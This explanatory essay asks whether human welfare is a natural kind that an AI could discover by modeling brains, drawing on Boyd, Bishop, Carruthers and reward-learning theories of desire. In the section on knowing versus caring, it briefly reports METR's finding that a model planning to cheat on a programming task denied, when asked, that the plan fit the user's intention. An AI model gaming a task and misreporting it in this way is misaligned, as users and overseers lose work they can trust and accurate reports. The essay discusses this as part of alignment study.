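# Is human welfare a natural kind that an AI could find by modeling brains?

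## What the question asks

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person living it. Philosophers distinguish it from other ways in which a life can be good. A gift to charity, for example, may be morally admirable but do little for the giver. People usually want things that they also enjoy and that do them good, so the question of which of these welfare consists in rarely comes up. But people sometimes want things that they barely enjoy and that harm them. A woman who has smoked for thirty years may crave a cigarette within minutes of waking, yet barely enjoy most of the cigarettes she smokes. She knows the damage to her lungs, has tried four times to stop, and would pay to lose the craving.

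Anyone who wanted to help her would have to decide which of these facts matter. So would the designers of an AI system that learned about her from her behavior, which consists mostly of buying cigarettes. The question is whether welfare is a real category in nature that a learning system could discover by studying brains and behavior, much as chemists discovered the composition of water. The alternative is that "welfare" is a label people attach to several different things for their own purposes.

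### Three theories of welfare

Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. The view is attractive because it is hard to see how anything could benefit a person who never enjoys it. The best-known objection is the experience machine, a thought experiment the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1974. The machine would give its user a lifetime of whatever experiences she thought most valuable, such as writing a great novel. She would not know she was on it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a serious mistake, because people want to do things and to be a certain way, and the machine supplies only the experience of doing and being so.

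Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from an activity when they pursue it for its own sake. A hedonist should therefore expect people to value real achievement, and to recoil from the experience machine, even if pleasure is all that benefits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the example.

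The standoff matters for finding welfare by modeling brains. The brain of the imaginary novelist on the machine could, in principle, go through the same states as the brain of a real one. If Nozick is right, one of those lives is better than the other, but a model of brains alone would score them the same, so it would also have to cover the person's dealings with the world. If the hedonist is right, welfare consists entirely of what happens inside the head.

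Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants. Their view handles the machine case, because the novelist wants to write a novel and never does so on the machine. It also suited economists, who found pleasure hard to measure but could infer preferences from choices. But some desires seem not worth satisfying. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a free, endlessly available drug that causes a strong desire for itself every morning. Taking it brings no pleasure, and going without it brings suffering. If welfare were the sum of satisfied desires, starting on the drug would be a good way to improve one's life.

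Some desire theorists try to repair this by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's whole life, so that the smoker's wish to quit outranks her craving for the next cigarette. Others count only the desires she would have if she knew all the relevant facts. But full information may not be enough. John Rawls described a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, while others take the case as proof that wanting something cannot be what makes it good.

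The third group, objective list theorists, hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in their own right, whether or not they bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. "Flourishing" often means welfare in this broader sense of functioning well and having such goods, which also include health and achievement. The objective list view fits the common thought that people want to write novels because novels are worth writing, and not the other way round. Critics call the view elitist because it implies that something can be good for a person who neither wants nor enjoys it. Some list theorists answer with a hybrid view, in which the listed goods count only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

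All three theories can imply that the smoker should stop, but their disagreement matters more than this suggests. Suppose a company sold a pill that made every cigarette harmless and delightful. A hedonist would have little reason to object. A desire theorist would ask whether she still wanted to quit, and a list theorist would ask what the habit crowded out. Theories that agree about ordinary lives can therefore disagree once someone gains new powers to change people, and we could not tell from records of ordinary lives which theory was right.

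### Water, species and clusters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines a natural kind as a grouping that follows divisions in nature itself, not ones that people have drawn for their own purposes. Water is the standard example. Its samples share a molecular structure, H2O, which explains much of how they behave, so a chemist who has studied one sample can predict how others will behave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts such groupings with "footwear under $100", a category that reflects a shopper's budget. Another contrasting example, from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds*, is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which might include a passport and a cat. Someone who learns that an object belongs to that category learns almost nothing else about it.

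Biological species support prediction too, but their members vary more than samples of water do. Sunflowers tend to have tall stems, rough leaves and large yellow heads, yet a stunted plant with a pale head is still a sunflower. Biologists have not found an inner property that defines a species the way being H2O defines water. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd, 1988) offers an account that fits such cases, the homeostatic property cluster. Homeostasis is the way a body keeps itself steady, for instance by holding its temperature, and Boyd used the term partly as a metaphor.

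A homeostatic property cluster is a family of properties that often, but not always, occur together, either because some of them help cause the others, or because an underlying mechanism maintains them, or both. In a species, interbreeding is one such mechanism. The clustering must also have important effects, which is why scientists find the category useful. They have to find out which properties belong to the cluster through research, not from a dictionary definition.

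Clusters like this have vague borders, and Boyd argued that the vagueness is part of the kind, not a sign of ignorance. When one species gives rise to another, some populations fall in between, and even knowing every fact about them would not determine which species they belong to. A biologist could choose to draw a sharp line, but it would hide the gradual variation that evolution depends on.

Boyd's other example, health, is closer to human welfare. Medical theory can sometimes show, against first impressions, that one patient is healthier than another, but for some pairs of patients there is no answer. Boyd observed that if researchers running a trial had to rank those pairs anyway, they would try to choose a rule that didn't favor any treatment. A natural kind is supposed to guide people toward some generalizations over others, so the researchers' caution shows that the extra precision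 would be artificial.

Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, objected that Boyd's requirement of a mechanism is too strict. The structure of a water molecule is not a mechanism in any ordinary sense, and the properties of an up quark may go together as a matter of basic law. Slater proposed to require only that the cluster of properties be stable. Welfare could then qualify more easily, because researchers might show that friendship, health and enjoyment reliably accompany one another long before they could explain why.

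If welfare is a natural kind, it is presumably more like health than like water, and Boyd himself extended the cluster idea to human goods. In that case, the absence of a single marker of welfare in the brain would do little to show that it isn't a natural kind. But the goods in the cluster must still occur together, and for a reason. The smoker is a difficult case because her craving no longer goes with the other goods. A cluster can still be a natural kind despite exceptions like her if they are uncommon or if something identifiable, such as addiction, explains them, but not if they are the normal condition of human life.

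There may also be more than one correct way to sort the same things. Biologists group organisms by species when they study ancestry and by diet when they study ecosystems, and many philosophers regard both groupings as natural. A learning system might likewise find a real category in data about human brains other than the one people mean by welfare.

### "Wanting", "liking" and cognitive desire

In everyday English, "want" covers both a smoker's craving and her resolution to quit. Neuroscientists have found it useful to separate the two. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, put certain words in quotation marks when they refer to processes that researchers can detect from the outside and that can occur with or without a conscious feeling.

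"Wanting", or incentive salience, is the pull that a reward or its cue exerts. It depends on brain systems that use the chemical messenger dopamine. It tends to peak briefly when a person meets a cue or vividly imagines the reward, and it makes the cue itself attractive and hard to ignore. The smoker feels it when she smells smoke outside a bar. Cognitive desire is wanting in the ordinary sense, a conscious goal based on memory and the expected results of an action, such as her plan to quit by the summer. "Liking" is the brain's core hedonic reaction to a reward, which researchers can measure in facial reactions even when the subject cannot report it, while pleasure is felt enjoyment.

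These usually occur together. "Wanting" makes a cognitive desire more urgent and helps turn it into action. But they can also occur separately, and Berridge counts addiction as a case where "wanting" grows far beyond what the person enjoys or has decided to pursue.

With this vocabulary, the philosophical theories need to be more specific. A desire theorist has to say which sort of desire counts, and Parfit's drug seems much less troubling if only cognitive desire does. A hedonist has to say whether a "liking" reaction that nobody feels does anyone any good. Some scientists would reject the hedonist's question as confused. Joseph LeDoux, a neuroscientist known for his work on fear, holds that an emotion is always a conscious feeling and that verbal reports are the best evidence of it. None of these terms stands for flourishing, and whether flourishing has a distinct counterpart in the brain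 is a separate question.

### Four claims

The question involves two kinds of AI system. Developers train a predictive model to forecast what people do, say or report, or how their brains respond. Given the smoker's history, it might forecast that she will buy a pack on Friday. Developers train a reward model on human choices or ratings, often collected by showing people two answers and recording which they prefer. The reward model learns to score new answers, and the developers then train another AI to earn high scores.

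The question in the title bundles together four claims:

1. Different processes in the brain underlie wanting something, enjoying it and doing well.
2. One of these states, or some cluster of them, is welfare.
3. A model that predicts people well would represent welfare.
4. People could locate that representation inside the model and use it, for example as a training target for another AI.

Each of these claims can be true while others are false. Experiments may well establish that the brain separates wanting from enjoying, but two people who accept every measurement can still disagree about the experience machine, and so about what welfare is. The claim about representation also doesn't depend on welfare being a natural kind. Because customers shop by price, a retailer's model of them would probably represent "footwear under $100", which is not a natural kind. Welfare might also be a natural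 kind that some models don't represent. A model might forecast cigarette sales very well from prices and habits without representing whether smoking is good for anyone.

A model can represent something without showing where in the model it is. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay on whether AI might come to share human values without special effort, illustrates this with a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. The simulation contains their values somewhere, since it can predict whatever those values lead them to do. But it doesn't show which arrangements of molecules are the values, and without knowing that, nobody could use them as a target. Real neural networks cannot track every molecule, so they have to summarize. Wentworth put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple representation of human values at about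 70 percent, though he has since described it as less certain that values themselves, as opposed to the things people value, form such a natural summary. He is also writing about what people value, which may differ from what is good for them.

### Knowing and caring

Even if all four claims are true, an AI might represent human welfare accurately and do nothing to promote it. A tobacco company's marketing department may understand a smoker's craving better than her doctor does and use that knowledge to sell her more cigarettes. An AI can be said to "know" what is good for people if it has a representation of it that supports accurate predictions. For the AI to "care", that representation would also have to help steer its actions toward making people better off.

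*Orthogonality*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that understanding and values vary independently, so a mind can be intelligent enough to understand kindness without valuing it. There is some evidence of this gap in existing systems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that a model which had planned to cheat on a programming task answered "no" ten times out of ten when asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention.

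Understanding and concern may be more closely connected in people. *Human Values Are Contingent*, from the same supplement, traces part of human empathy to a shortcut: people can model others using their own brains, which have the same design, so imagining another's pain is a little like having it. An AI that learns to predict people does not start with a humanlike brain to reuse, so there is less reason to expect it to develop sympathy as well.

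Knowledge could still make concern easier to instill. Wentworth considered a system that already has a simple representation of human values when its developers begin training it on data about what people want. Such data are only a proxy for what people value, but using the representation might be the easiest way for the system to score well. For this to happen, the data must be good enough to point toward the representation but too noisy for the system to learn the quirks of the collection process instead. Wentworth was not sure that any data would meet both conditions. Even assuming that the simple representation exists, he gave this route a 10 to 20 percent chance of working.

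## Welfare as a self-sustaining cluster of goods

Boyd presented his account of property clusters in an essay about ethics because he thought moral goodness was probably one of them. The essay defended moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and that people can discover which ones by much the same methods they use in science. To make the case, he needed an example of a moral property that researchers could study. He called his proposal homeostatic consequentialism because it judges actions by their effects on a self-sustaining cluster of human goods. It is a theory of what makes actions and policies morally good, but a small change would make it a theory of welfare.

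### Goods that support one another

The proposal begins with human needs, some of which are medical and others psychological or social. Boyd's tentative list of the psychological and social needs includes love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and intellectual life, and physical recreation. Whatever satisfies an important need is a human good. Boyd left the exact list to research and thought that some historical changes had already served as experiments. He argued that people could not have learned how much they need art until some societies gave at least one class the leisure to make and enjoy it.

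Boyd then claimed that these goods support one another, provided that people pursue them in moderation. A woman with close friends has people to look after her when she is ill, and good health lets her keep up her friendships. Moderation matters because a woman who trains for six hours a day may have no time for friends. Boyd suggested that social arrangements also help, including mutual respect, democracy, fairly equal social relations, courtesy and ready access to education. They help keep human goods together, roughly as interbreeding helps keep the traits of a species together.

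He defined moral goodness by the cluster and the mechanisms that hold it together. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it helps people obtain the goods or strengthens the mechanisms.

Anyone who thinks welfare consists of many goods has to explain what to do when they conflict. Boyd compared the problem to designing a car. Drivers want economy, performance, comfort and durability, and a designer who maximizes one will spoil the others. A good designer balances them, and better engineering allows more of all four. Similarly, affordable childcare can ease a conflict between work and family that careful choices alone would not remove.

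This unity would also explain why moral theories with very different principles agree about most real cases. If friendship, health and enjoyment usually rise and fall together, it makes little difference which of them a theory weighs most heavily. The theories diverge over imaginary cases that separate these goods. Boyd thought that many of those cases have no right answer, just as some populations fall between two species. The experience machine may be an example of a case with no right answer.

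Boyd meant his cluster to be social, in that satisfying one person's needs tends to help satisfy other people's. But he added in a note that he was inclined to think individual well-being has a cluster definition too. That claim is easier to defend in one way, because it doesn't require one person's welfare to support anyone else's. A factory owner's health, marriage and pride in her work may sustain one another while her workers go without. This is awkward for Boyd's account of moral goodness, but it fits a cluster account of her own welfare.

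### The network theory

The philosopher Michael Bishop developed a theory much like the one in Boyd's note, first in *The Network Theory of Well-Being* (2012) and then in a 2015 book. He begins with an imaginary woman, Felicity, whose life is going well. She has a happy relationship and close friends, keeps fit by playing racquetball, which she enjoys, and finds her work successful and satisfying. Bishop says her well-being is the whole arrangement, because these facts about her cause one another. A hedonist would say that her enjoyment is what makes her well off, and that the rest matters as a cause of it.

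Curiosity, confidence, optimism, regular exercise and her friends' support help her do her work well. Success then raises her income, makes her more optimistic and confident, and strengthens some of her relationships. Optimism also helps her through setbacks, and getting through them gives her more reason to be optimistic. Her friends and partner give her practical and emotional support, which makes her more trusting, outgoing and generous, and those traits make her a better friend and partner. Racquetball gives her energy and good moods, which make her more likely to play again the next week.

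Bishop calls this a positive causal network. It can include feelings, attitudes, traits, behavior and success in the world, such as in a marriage or a career. If he is right, part of Felicity's welfare lies outside her head.

Many self-sustaining networks are bad. A smoker's craving leads to a cigarette, which relieves the craving for an hour but maintains the dependence that will bring it back. For Bishop, a network is positive if it contains relatively many states that feel good, that tend to produce good feelings, that the person values, or that her culture values. He offers this as a provisional way to recognize positive networks and hopes something better will replace it.

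On Bishop's account, a stronger network gives a person more welfare. A network is stronger if it would last longer and survive in a wider range of plausible circumstances. If Felicity lost her job, her friends and confidence might help her find another, but a woman whose confidence came entirely from her job might lose much more. A network usually gets stronger when its states become more intense, as when a marriage grows closer, or when it gains new states, such as friendships.

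People without any such network can still be better or worse off. To account for them, Bishop imagines removing links from a thriving life one at a time. Eventually the network no longer exists, though no particular removal destroys it, and the remaining pieces still do the person some good. He calls these pieces fragments, which are states that could be significant links in a positive network for that person, given her personality, goals and general dispositions. One of his characters, George, has no network but is better off laughing at a silent film than brooding over his latest misery.

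What counts as a fragment varies from person to person. Bishop's misanthrope, Arthur, cannot thrive in close relationships, so having a friend does not in itself improve his welfare, although the friend might help him in other ways. A state that is usually good can also weaken a fragment if it makes a full network harder to reach. For example, Bishop cites evidence that optimism in older people predicts depression after stressful events.

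### A draw on common sense and a win on the science

Bishop proposes to test theories of welfare against scientific evidence as well as intuitions, because experts' intuitions conflict. Experts disagree, for example, about the experience machine and about whether posthumous fame can benefit the person who wanted it. If each of them relies on her own intuitions, each may end up with an elegant theory that the others have no reason to accept. Bishop assumes that welfare is a real condition, which ordinary people talk about and psychologists study, and looks for the condition that best explains what both groups have found. He doesn't claim that his theory fits everyone's intuitions best, or even his own perfectly. He hopes only that it will do as well as the older theories on common sense, and he expects it to do better on the scientific evidence. This approach is unusual. According to Brown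 and Potter (2024), in *Integrating the Philosophy and Psychology of Well-Being*, philosophers and psychologists mostly study well-being without reference to each other, although calls to combine their work are growing.

The network theory and its older rivals plausibly agree in most cases. Pleasure may be the best single indicator of a strong network, so a hedonist will usually be right about who is doing well. Well-informed people mostly want good relationships, health and productive work, so satisfying their desires will usually strengthen their networks. Bishop can often explain why the older theories fail where they look weakest. If counting grass brought Rawls's mathematician nothing but discomfort and ridicule, she would get what she wanted and be worse off for it. Bishop also agrees with Nozick that life in the experience machine is worse for the person living it. The network theory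 can explain this because the machine cuts many of the links in the novelist's life. Her confidence no longer helps her write, and she finishes no books that could make her more confident.

Bishop's scientific argument concerns positive psychology, the study of what makes lives go well. Psychologists have trouble defining the field. Some definitions are vague, such as the study of "what goes right in life", and others are long lists that run from contentment to courage, tolerance and the work ethic. Bishop argues that the field makes sense as the study of positive causal networks. A typical experiment tests one link, for instance by putting people in a good mood and finding that they rate job candidates more highly. The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson described a more general loop. Positive emotions widen the range of things people think of doing, which helps them build lasting skills and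 relationships. Bishop adds that these resources tend to bring success and further positive emotion.

This may well be the best description of what positive psychologists study, but it doesn't follow that the network is what benefits people. Cardiologists study diet, exercise, stress and blood pressure together because they affect one another, but a good diet isn't part of what a healthy heart consists of. A hedonist can accept every link in Felicity's life and say that the network matters because it produces pleasure. A review of Bishop's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar point about desire theorists, who can value such networks because they help people get what they want.

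### Unconnected lives and harmful networks

The same review also explains when it would be reasonable to identify the network with welfare. The first condition is that human lives generally settle into self-sustaining patterns, whether good, bad or in between, and tend to return to them after a shock. The second is that the people most observers consider thriving are the ones in the good patterns. If both conditions held, a natural kind would roughly coincide with what both ordinary people and philosophers call well-being, and it would be hard to deny that it was well-being.

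Bishop's own claim is weaker, because he allows for a large middle group of people whose lives contain good and bad fragments that don't form a unified system, such as someone who does well at work and neglects his family. As the reviewer notes, this makes the theory easier to reconcile with the evidence but less compelling as an account of welfare. Most comparisons of welfare are between ordinary lives, and if those lives are mostly fragments, the natural kind covers only people at the extremes.

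An example in Bishop's blog essay *Feelin' Groovy* sharpens the difficulty. Sam has all the states that make up a positive network, but without the causal connections between them, perhaps because a demon sends them to him at random. Sam seems to be doing very well, and Bishop agrees, because he counts fragments of positive networks toward welfare. But if Sam can do about as well as Felicity without the links, then the links contribute little to her welfare except to make it last. Bishop can reply that fragments count only because of the networks they could belong to, much as a heart in a jar is a heart because of what hearts do in bodies. That explains why Sam's goods belong in the same category as Felicity's, but not why they are good for him.

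Sue is the opposite case. Her relationships, achievements and projects support one another, and she values them all, but she is miserable and feels no pleasure. On Bishop's theory, she has a positive network, so she has well-being. He accepts that this may seem wrong, but argues that we can accept the theory that best explains all the evidence even if it occasionally gives a counterintuitive result. That is fair as a general rule, but misery seems close to the center of what a theory of welfare should explain.

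Bishop argues that getting richer does not by itself give Dickens's miser Scrooge well-being, because a positive network must consist mostly of states that its owner finds pleasant or valuable. But Scrooge does value money, as did many of his contemporaries, so the definition does not obviously exclude him. A man in a cult would be a harder case. His devotion earns him praise, the praise deepens his devotion, and isolation from outsiders protects both. He enjoys this life, everyone he knows values it, and it could survive almost anything. If a network's strength is its durability, he is doing very well, and a doubt that might lead him to leave would harm him. Some people will accept that conclusion, while others will think it confuses how long a way of life would last with how good it is.

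In each of these cases, the causal structure alone does not distinguish a good network from a bad one. Bishop has to appeal to what feels good and what people value, and a hedonist or a desire theorist may conclude that these are what matter for welfare.

### Why want what psychologists study?

Even if researchers established that positive networks are a natural kind, a parent might still wonder why she should want one for her child. People expect a theory of welfare to identify what is worth having for one's own sake, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubted that a theory could settle this by successfully explaining psychological research. Someone who finds Aristotle's ideal of a virtuous life convincing has no obvious reason to give it up just because psychologists study something else.

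The reviewer suggested Bishop might answer that people already care about positive networks, since otherwise "well-being" wouldn't refer to them. Bishop's own reply, in *The Normative and the Descriptive*, is that if the evidence shows that a person's welfare is identical to her networks and fragments, and her welfare is valuable for her, then so are the networks and fragments. Anyone who raises the objection already agrees that welfare is valuable. The argument is valid, but the critic will question whether welfare is identical to networks and fragments. If it makes sense to ask whether a network is worth having, the critic can treat that as evidence that the network isn't welfare, and the dispute returns to how much weight intuitions deserve against scientific evidence.

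Bishop refuses to explain why networks are valuable, because that would require a general theory of value, and he thinks such theories are far more controversial than his theory of welfare. He does accept that a normal person who understands that something would promote her welfare should have some motivation to do it, and few people would be indifferent to a life full of things they enjoy and value. But he sees no need to show that every rational agent must care about welfare, since a theory can be correct even if some people are indifferent to its subject.

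Boyd had similarly accepted that a nonhuman system with a powerful enough theory of human psychology might understand the facts about moral goodness without feeling sympathy, and might be indifferent to them.

### Moral Twin Earth

If goodness is a cluster that nobody has fully described, it is unclear how the word "good" came to refer to it, especially since people disagree so much about what is good. Boyd's answer resembles a standard account of "water". People drank and washed in H2O for thousands of years before they knew its composition, and their contact with it shaped how they used the word. He proposed that, in general, a word refers to a kind if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that kind.

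Hilary Putnam tested ideas about "water" by imagining Twin Earth, a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Most people judge that "water" means H2O here and XYZ there, so a visitor from Earth who said that the liquid wasn't water would not really be contradicting the locals. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend a parallel argument against Boyd, which they first published in 1991. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" as we do, to decide how to act and to judge one another. Suppose that maximizing happiness regulates our use of the word, while conformity to principles that everyone could follow regulates theirs. Boyd's theory seems to imply that the word refers to different properties on the two planets. Yet if we call an act good and they deny it, we seem to disagree with them about the act.

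The same argument applies to welfare. Twins might use "well-being" in a way that follows a cluster built around honor and tranquility, while our use follows one built around friendship and enjoyment. They would say that a respected hermit is living well, and we would say that he isn't. We seem to disagree with them about the hermit rather than misunderstand their word. If so, "well-being" cannot simply name whichever cluster has shaped its use.

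In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen replies that critics overlook part of Boyd's account. A community's word refers to goodness only if the community uses it in a way that makes its beliefs about goodness more accurate as it keeps reasoning. Suppose the people on both planets reason carefully for a long time, without bias or bad luck. If their views converge, they were very likely talking about one property from the start and had rival theories of it, so Boyd can agree that the dispute was real. If their views never converge, they must differ in the role the word plays in their lives, in their starting beliefs, or in the reliability of their methods. Once we imagine such a difference in detail, it is no longer obvious that they mean the same thing by "good".

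Another reply suits welfare particularly well because it draws on health. In *The Rules of "Goodness"*, Bloomfield (2003) agrees with Horgan and Timmons that "good" doesn't behave like "water", but argues that it behaves like "healthy". On his Medical Twin Earth, adults wear little in winter and have no water heaters because they believe that warmth weakens the heart and the immune system. If their bodies differ from ours in the relevant ways, both populations may be right about what is healthy for them. If their bodies are the same as ours, at least one population is wrong, and finding out which might take very difficult research. We wouldn't conclude in either case that health is unreal, or that the two planets' doctors mean different things by "healthy".

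The same could hold for the hermit, if the two planets agreed about clear cases such as constant pain. Boyd described a more damaging possibility, in which human goods have two or more stable arrangements, each neglecting some goods that another protects, and human nature rules out any better combination. One society might secure close families by severely restricting personal freedom, while another might protect freedom but greatly weaken family ties. The needs people felt most strongly would then depend partly on the society that raised them. Boyd conceded that this would refute moral realism as he had defended it. For welfare, it would mean that there were several kinds where people had assumed one.

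### Predictions

The cluster view has the advantage that evidence could count against it. If human goods sustain one another, an improvement in one should lead to improvements in others, and the gains should last. Losses should spread in the same way. For example, people who join a program that helps them make friends should tend to be healthier or more confident a few years later than similar people who didn't join.

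A finding that happy people have more friends would not show that happiness and friendship sustain each other, since a cheerful temperament or a good income could cause both. Boyd's definition allows an underlying mechanism, such as a common cause, to hold a cluster together, but Bishop's loops require the goods to affect one another. If temperament explained nearly the whole pattern, helping a lonely man make friends would do little for the rest of his life. Testing whether the goods affect one another takes experiments, or studies that follow the same people for years.

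This account also predicts that a model that forecasts many different things about people would do better if it tracked the strength of each person's network, because that one summary would help it forecast her health, career, marriage and speed of recovery from a setback. A model with a single narrow task would gain less. An insurer forecasting only hospital visits, for example, might do almost as well with age and blood pressure. Researchers could test this by comparing forecasts from a single overall summary with forecasts from separate scores for mood, health and relationships. If the separate scores forecast people's lives much better, human goods are probably less unified than Boyd and Bishop supposed.

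## Pleasure or desire as the real kind

If human goods turned out to be less unified than Boyd and Bishop supposed, welfare might not be a natural kind, but some individual goods still could be. Similarly, the word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in composition. Each mineral is a natural kind, although jade is not. Pleasure and desire are the leading candidates among human goods, because each is the basis of a theory of welfare and neuroscientists study both.

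### What pleasures have in common

Pleasure seems an unpromising candidate for a natural kind because pleasant experiences feel so different from one another. Parfit compared the pleasures of quenching a fierce thirst, hearing music, working out a difficult problem, reading a tragic play and knowing that one's child is happy, and he denied that these share any distinctive quality. Yet people readily classify all of them as pleasant, which suggests that they have something in common. Philosophers call this conflict the heterogeneity problem. It is a particular problem for hedonists, who measure how well a life goes by its pleasure and so must explain what pleasure is.

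One response is that pleasant experiences share nothing but the person's attitude toward them. *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire* (Heathwood, 2006) defends a version of this view, on which a sensation is a pleasure because the person wants it. Others think pleasures do feel alike, though not in an obvious way. Pleasantness might resemble loudness, which every sound has to some degree. Or it might resemble being colored, which red and blue things share although they look different.

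Broi, in *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, argues that philosophers cannot settle what pleasure is by examining their own experiences. Some who have tried report a common quality, such as a positive buzz, and others report none. Failing to find one doesn't prove it is absent, because an experience can have a component that nobody can pick out. People cannot separate the taste of a strawberry from its smell by concentrating on its flavor, and those who gradually lose their sense of smell tend to complain first that they can't taste things. The rival theories also disagree about whether pleasure could in principle occur by itself. It could if it is a separate feeling, but not if it is an aspect of other experiences, as loudness is of sound. Introspection may show what an experience is like, but it doesn't show which parts could exist without the others.

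Broi would set the problem aside and ask whether pleasure is a natural kind. He starts from features of pleasure that usually occur together. People are conscious of pleasant experiences, want them to continue, judge them favorably, seek them out again and regard them as good. Most theories choose one of these features as the essence of pleasure and struggle to explain the rest. On Boyd's account of kinds, researchers could instead look for an underlying mechanism that explains why the features occur together. Two pleasures could then belong to the same kind even if they felt nothing alike. Broi cites evidence that the same brain areas produce a wide variety of pleasures, but thinks it is too soon for a firm conclusion.

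### Carruthers on valence

The philosopher Peter Carruthers is more confident and proposes a broader kind, valence, which is the positive or negative character he finds in pains, pleasures, emotions, moods and felt desires. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, summarizes the evidence Carruthers drew from cognitive science. The same brain network responds to food, money, sights, touches and imagined pleasures. Paracetamol dulls physical pain, emotional pain and pleasure. People can also choose between a film and a restaurant meal by imagining each and comparing how pleasant they seem. Carruthers argues that they couldn't do this unless the two pleasures had some property in common.

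Barlassina agrees that valence is a natural kind but allows that these arguments may not be conclusive. The finding about paracetamol is suggestive, though one drug can affect two different processes. The argument from choice is weaker than it looks, because the brain might assign comparable values to pleasures that have little else in common, just as shoppers can compare apples with haircuts by price.

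In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) applies Boyd's framework to affective states. These states usually begin with an appraisal, a fast and often unconscious assessment of something's value. When a hiker sees a bear, the appraisal raises her heart rate, prepares her to run and makes the experience unpleasant. These reactions occur together because they have a common cause, so affective states form a homeostatic property cluster, with valence as one of the properties.

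Valence also guides learning. If an apple tastes better than a person expected, her brain raises the value it stores for apples. Someone who gets sick after eating chicken salad may find chicken disgusting for weeks. Carruthers concludes that valence represents adaptive value, or roughly how much things of that sort helped human ancestors survive and reproduce.

Barlassina thinks that valence is instead a command to get more of a pleasant experience or less of an unpleasant one. He imagines a saint who has helped to save a village and feels proud. Her pride represents her and her actions as good, yet it feels unpleasant because she believes that a servant of God should stay humble. Carruthers replies that people often can't stop looking at a gruesome accident, which is odd if their horror is a command to have less of the experience. The dispute continues, and *The informational profile of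 valence* (Martínez and Barlassina, 2026) offers a new argument for the command view.

The outcome affects how we should understand human motives. If valence is a command to get more or less of an experience, and it underlies every decision, then people always act to secure experiences for themselves. On Carruthers's own view, people can choose things in the world because those things seem good, and a parent who jumps into a river to save her child is not seeking a feeling of relief.

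Even if valence is a kind, it may not be a single quantity. Carruthers reports that largely separate brain networks process positive and negative valence, although people can compare how strong the two are. Walle (2023) notes that researchers disagree about valence's basic structure, including whether it is one dimension with pleasant and unpleasant ends. This complicates the hedonist's view that pleasure and pain add to and subtract from a single total. It doesn't refute that view, since a person can decide that a concert is worth a headache whether or not her brain processes pleasure and pain in the same place.

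### Valence or value

*Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, a 2026 conference paper, raises the more serious objection that Carruthers and others have conflated two kinds. Valence is the pleasant or unpleasant character of an experience, while value is an abstract measure that the brain uses to compare very different options, such as a meal and a sum of money. The brain regions that researchers associate with valence of every sort overlap substantially with those that compute value during choices. By contrast, most of the neural activity that accompanies pleasant and unpleasant tastes does not accompany pleasant and unpleasant sights. Even within vision, the response depends heavily on what the person is looking at.

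If the paper is right, Carruthers's common network and his argument from choice are evidence about value rather than pleasure. But overlap between brain regions is weak evidence for either side, because one region can have several functions. A better test would be to change either pleasure or value while keeping the other constant. For instance, a drug might make food less pleasant without affecting how much people would pay for it.

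Someone comparing two insurance policies assigns a value to each without enjoying either. If the brain's common scale measures value in this sense, that matters most to hedonists, because using the scale to measure welfare would measure something closer to preference than to pleasure.

Researchers may also use "affect" to mean different things. Aydede (2018), in *Sensory versus Core Affect*, observed that neuroscientists mostly study the pleasantness of particular sensations, such as a sweet taste. Many emotion psychologists study core affect, a person's overall feeling at a given moment, which combines how good or bad she feels with how alert she is. Some of them say that chocolate is pleasant only in the sense that it improves core affect. Aydede disagrees, since chocolate seems to lift people's moods because it is already pleasant. He found no clear account of how the two kinds of affect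 are related, so a discovery about the taste of sugar may reveal little about what makes a person feel good overall.

### Desire as what the brain treats as a reward

Philosophers disagree about the nature of desire too. Many think that wanting something is just having a tendency to bring it about. Warren Quinn's counterexample was a man who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. The man has the tendency but doesn't seem to want the radios on.

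In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), the philosopher Timothy Schroeder argued that of three features associated with desire (action, pleasure and reward), reward is the essential one. He and Nomy Arpaly developed the theory in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024) explains the method behind it, which Schroeder called natural kindism. The method starts with the ordinary role of a mental state. Desires, for example, typically cause people to act intentionally. Researchers then look for whatever plays that role in the brain. If they find one kind of system that works in much the same way in everyone, they identify desires with states of that system. Anything they then learn about the system is also a discovery about desire, even if it contradicts what people had assumed.

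The search for a single kind can also fail. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that basic emotions such as anger have a very different neural basis from more complex emotions. He concluded that emotion is at best two kinds, like jade, and that scientists should stop using the word in their explanations.

For desire, Arpaly and Schroeder think the search succeeds. It leads to the brain's reward-learning system, whose main messenger is dopamine. The system continuously computes how much reward to expect next and how much is arriving now. It learns from the difference:

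prediction error = reward received − reward expected

Suppose a woman's reward system assigns a café's coffee an expected value of 3, and the coffee turns out to be worth 5. The error is +2, so the system raises the coffee's stored value, and she becomes more likely to go back. If the coffee is worth only 1, the error is −2 and the stored value falls. If it is worth exactly 3, the error is zero and the stored value stays the same.

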